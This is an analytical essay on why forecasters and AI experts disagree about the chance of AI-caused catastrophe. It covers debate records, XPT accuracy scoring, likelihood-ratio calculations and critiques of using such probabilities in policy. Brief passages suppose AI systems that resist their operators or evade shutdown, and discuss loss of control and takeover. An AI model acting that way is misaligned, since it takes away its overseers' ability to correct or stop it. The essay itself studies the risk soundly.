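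In a recorded call, Wesley, from the concerned group, compared humanity to a driver whose car keeps accelerating and has no working brakes. Wesley couldn't say exactly how the driver would die, but wasn't reassured that there had been no crash so far. Blake thought a crash was quite possible, but compared predicting extinction by 2100 to predicting that the car would crash within one particular tenth of a mile. Blake was also suspicious of any theory that places the decisive moment within the lifetimes of people now alive.

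Blake also admitted that current safeguards didn't look good enough and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how anyone could believe this and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for countless possibilities that no one had thought of. Wesley asked why humans should be fine in 99% of those. They ended the call without an answer, and this seems to be the closest the project came to finding the source of their disagreement.

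The same difference shaped which steps people counted in an argument. Sceptics, like Carlsmith, counted what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants, like Soares, counted what must go right for it to survive.

Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about whether a willingness to trust long arguments counts against the concerned group. One asked whether its members also trusted such arguments on other subjects, because if not, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, which takes a longer argument than pointing out that it never has. The first commenter accepted this but thought it didn't help, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when there is a good reason for making them. If an argument fails to persuade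 a group of people with excellent forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough.

This last point has some force, but how much depends on whether success with short-range questions carries over to long-range ones like this. The sceptics' own tests were also hard to pass in advance, because someone who will accept only a real demonstration of dangerous AI can't be persuaded by an argument, even a correct one.

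### Does knowing more make people worry more?

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that some of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity with the main ideas in AI safety. In Field's survey of AI experts, many were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about these ideas, and those who knew least were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

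This fits the ESPAI results and may help explain the low estimates of some AI researchers, though here too worried people may read more about the subject. But ignorance can't explain why the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration hardly changed their views after typically spending 80 hours on the arguments.

According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Field also found two opposed camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't. The 2023 sceptics fit the first camp fairly well, since many of them expected AI to stay more like a tool and to affect the world much as the internet has. To someone who thinks of AI this way, a more capable system is mostly a better tool, so rapid progress gives little reason to worry. They would find it much harder to explain a system that resisted its operators without being told to.

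## Does past accuracy show whose estimate to trust?

Forecasters' past accuracy is little help in choosing between high and low estimates of AI risk. AI experts have predicted the speed of AI progress better than superforecasters have. But the most accurate short-run forecasters in the XPT were not clearly more or less worried about the long run than everyone else.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, the organisers could score 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, on AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse,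 scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition-style problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
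| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps people who work on a technology usually expect a lot from it, which made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

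Individual participants of both kinds did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would always put the chance of human extinction at zero, so a good score on these questions is little evidence of how well a forecaster judges the risk of extinction.

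The institute also sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts had tended to give low estimates of AI risk, but those who were good at predicting events had not. But a test of 38 questions could easily miss a weak relationship.

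### How far should the AI results move us?

When two forecasters give different probabilities to something that then happens, the ratio of the probabilities measures how strongly the event favours one over the other. If the four AI results were independent pieces of evidence, we could multiply their ratios:

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65

Suppose someone began with equal confidence in the two groups and so put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 halfway between the superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI experts' 12%, at about 7.1%. After favouring the experts by 65 to 1, this person would be almost at the experts' figure:

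(65 × 12% + 1 × 2.13%) / 66 ≈ 11.9%

But 65 greatly overstates the evidence, because the four results had much the same cause. Language models improved faster than people expected, and a model that gets better at competition problems will probably do better at the Olympiad too.

Suppose an expert saw a 20% chance of rapid progress and a superforecaster saw 8%. Suppose also that both thought rapid progress would produce all four results and slow progress would produce none. Multiplying four ratios of 2.5 gives 39, but the results together favour the expert by only 2.5 to 1, because all four show only that progress was rapid. If the real results overlapped this completely, they would be worth about one typical ratio, or 2.8, and the person in the example would end up at 9.4% instead of 11.9%. The right factor is probably between 2.8 and 65. Finding it would require knowing how likely each group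 would have considered the Olympiad gold after seeing the other three results.

The calculation also assumes that accurate forecasts of exam scores make someone's forecast of catastrophe more trustworthy. A person could have predicted all four results and still expected humans to stay in charge, because the results concern how fast AI improves, not whether anyone can control it. The superforecasters' estimates suggest that expecting slow progress wasn't their main reason for optimism. Their median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 0.73% in the XPT and 0.88% in LEAP four years later, even though AI had improved much faster than they had forecast. The two groups aren't all the same people, but if expecting slow progress had kept the first estimate low, we would expect a bigger rise.

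### Forecasts since 2025

AI experts were also more accurate than superforecasters in a more recent comparison. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd thought a good rule would have been to expect whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

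Todd had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and several of its questions already have answers or are close to having them.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above the average forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
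| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Researchers' forecasts about mathematics were even further off. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

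Todd's comparison is less systematic than the XPT scoring. It mostly checks median forecasts against outcomes, and a median can be far off even if the forecaster gave the actual outcome a reasonable chance. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so a finding that others were too cautious fits a view Todd already held, although Todd's own forecasts were mostly too slow as well. Many of the misses again share one cause, which is that nobody could be sure in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

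Todd's "almost everyone" is a bit strong, because some forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. Respondents clearly underestimated AI on only one test, Cybench, by 20 percentage points.

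Most forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't have had large effects on GDP or employment by now. These effects may matter more than test scores, at least for a gradual loss of control, which requires people to hand decisions over to AI. Sceptics who expected slow economic change have so far been more accurate than those who expected slow technical progress. But AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected, so adoption hasn't been slower than forecast on every measure.

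The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't seem to have published its own scoring of LEAP yet. More XPT questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 / 0.91).

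Surviving until 2030 will be even weaker evidence. The XPT's AI experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by then at 0.35%, and its superforecasters put it at 0.01%, so if none happens, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003. High short-range estimates are easier to test. Ten years without a takeover would favour, by about 1.5 to 1, someone who saw almost no risk in that period over someone who put it at 35%. The debate project's best shared crux, whether evaluators find AI systems that can evade shutdown, would be more useful evidence than any exam score because it at least concerns control.

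### Does skill carry over to unprecedented events?

Crowds of forecasters generally do well on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four platforms, with forecasts made hours to years ahead. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the areas where the consequences are most serious.

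Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. Alexander thinks the next task is to learn how their performance declines on less standard questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Many of the most useful questions about AI catastrophe are of this kind, and nobody has measured how well human skill carries over to them either.

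The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think we have no reason to expect forecasters to have any skill at predicting whether AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have tried this for AI by looking at animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, notes that projecting from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that this estimate would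 apply only to today's technology.

A forecaster can also use a tested theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they can estimate the risk from thousands of small impacts and a physical model. No such model exists for the technology and politics that AI risk depends on. Carlsmith divides the problem into six steps, but the probability he gives each one is still a guess.

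That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read XPT participants' reasons and found hardly any quantitative models of what would happen after powerful AI arrived. One participant described a scenario in which AI accidentally kills everyone when it cools the planet to make computers run faster.

A good record could still justify trusting an estimate that comes without an explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary records can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion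 under another. A forecaster with an excellent record could therefore put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, ten thousand times too high, without anyone noticing.

The test is much easier if it includes only rare events. Suppose the cautious forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. If the forecasts were right, about three of the events should happen, and the chance of none happening would be only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A few hundred forecasts could therefore show that the forecaster exaggerates small risks. The harder problem is finding a few hundred events similar enough to an AI takeover for the result to be informative about AI risk.

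### Should these probabilities inform policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting AI risk as research, but object to governments using the results to justify restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models for anyone to download. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a number without a basis doesn't provide one. The stakes make this worse, because even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify almost any measure if officials take the 1% at face value.

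Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster with only a vague range in mind is safer choosing a number near the top of it. That incentive can't explain the XPT's long-range estimates, because the organisers scored those against other participants' forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof.

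Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer superforecasters' numbers to AI experts' if governments had to use somebody's, because past research found that domain experts forecast worse than trained generalists. The XPT scoring, published a year later, weakens that argument, because the two groups tied overall and the experts did much better on AI questions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that success in predicting AI milestones is evidence about who will predict the next ones. By their own standard, the experts' lead should add some weight to their estimates of how fast AI will advance, though not to their estimates of extinction risk.

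Refusing to use probabilities doesn't free a government from making a guess. Suppose a safety rule would cost the world $100 billion and reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth of whatever it is now. If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, and officials value each life at $1 million, the rule is worth its cost when the present chance p satisfies:

0.1 × p × 800 million × $1 million > $100 billion, so p > 0.125%

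Officials who reject this rule are acting as if the risk is below 0.125% or the rule won't work. Both XPT groups' medians for 2100 are well above that threshold, so it doesn't matter whose estimate we trust. If the rule cost $5 trillion, the threshold would be 6.25%. The experts' median of 12% is above that and the superforecasters' 2.13% is below it, so the decision would depend on whose estimate we trust.

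The weakest assumption in this example is that the rule cuts the risk by a tenth. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that an asteroid's path gives a clear estimate of what happens if nobody acts, while AI has no such baseline. Companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful, so it's hard to say what a world without safety work would look like. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes a more general version of this problem. A 20% forecast doesn't show officials whether a given action would change that probability, so the study recommends asking for forecasts under different policies.

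*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities for long-run and unprecedented events can be useful for policy. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, stresses accountability. If people state their beliefs about AI progress as numbers, others can later check who was right, which is much harder with phrases like "a serious risk". This is a good argument for publishing forecasts of what AI will be able to do in 2028. It helps less with forecasts of extinction, because if extinction happened, nobody would be alive to check which forecasts had been too low.

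People who favour using the estimates can also point out that groups with very different views agree that the risk isn't negligible. Even the sceptics in the 2023 debate project gave a median estimate of 0.1% for extinction or permanent collapse, which is high by the standards of almost any other safety decision. But the groups have read many of the same arguments, and members of the public gave far lower figures when the question included examples of rare events. The agreement therefore supports taking the danger seriously much more than it supports any particular percentage.

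Officials can also plan without settling on a percentage. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but says policymakers have other tools for dealing with uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues compare AI to a crisis over Taiwan, which military planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. They want governments to decide in advance which developments should make them revise their plans, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Planners still have to judge roughly how likely different scenarios are, though, to decide which are plausible enough to prepare for.

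Narayanan and Kapoor instead want governments to choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the danger, so they reject them. Another reader asked how they could be so confident of this when they consider the risk so uncertain, and whether good policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. This seems the strongest objection to their essay, because if we can't tell whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, we have as little basis for ruling out costly precautions as for demanding them.

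They don't seem to have withdrawn the argument since. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which sets out their wider view, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a separate species. By November 2026 they expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and took seriously the prospect that AI would automate AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. They favour a broad set of defences, with more effort on making society resilient, which fits the earlier advice to choose policies that don't depend on one risk estimate.

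They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Most of the AI forecasts scored so far, including all four in the XPT, are about tasks with easily checked answers. Forecasters who did well on those haven't yet shown that they can predict when AI will run a research programme without people, which matters more for whether humans could lose control.
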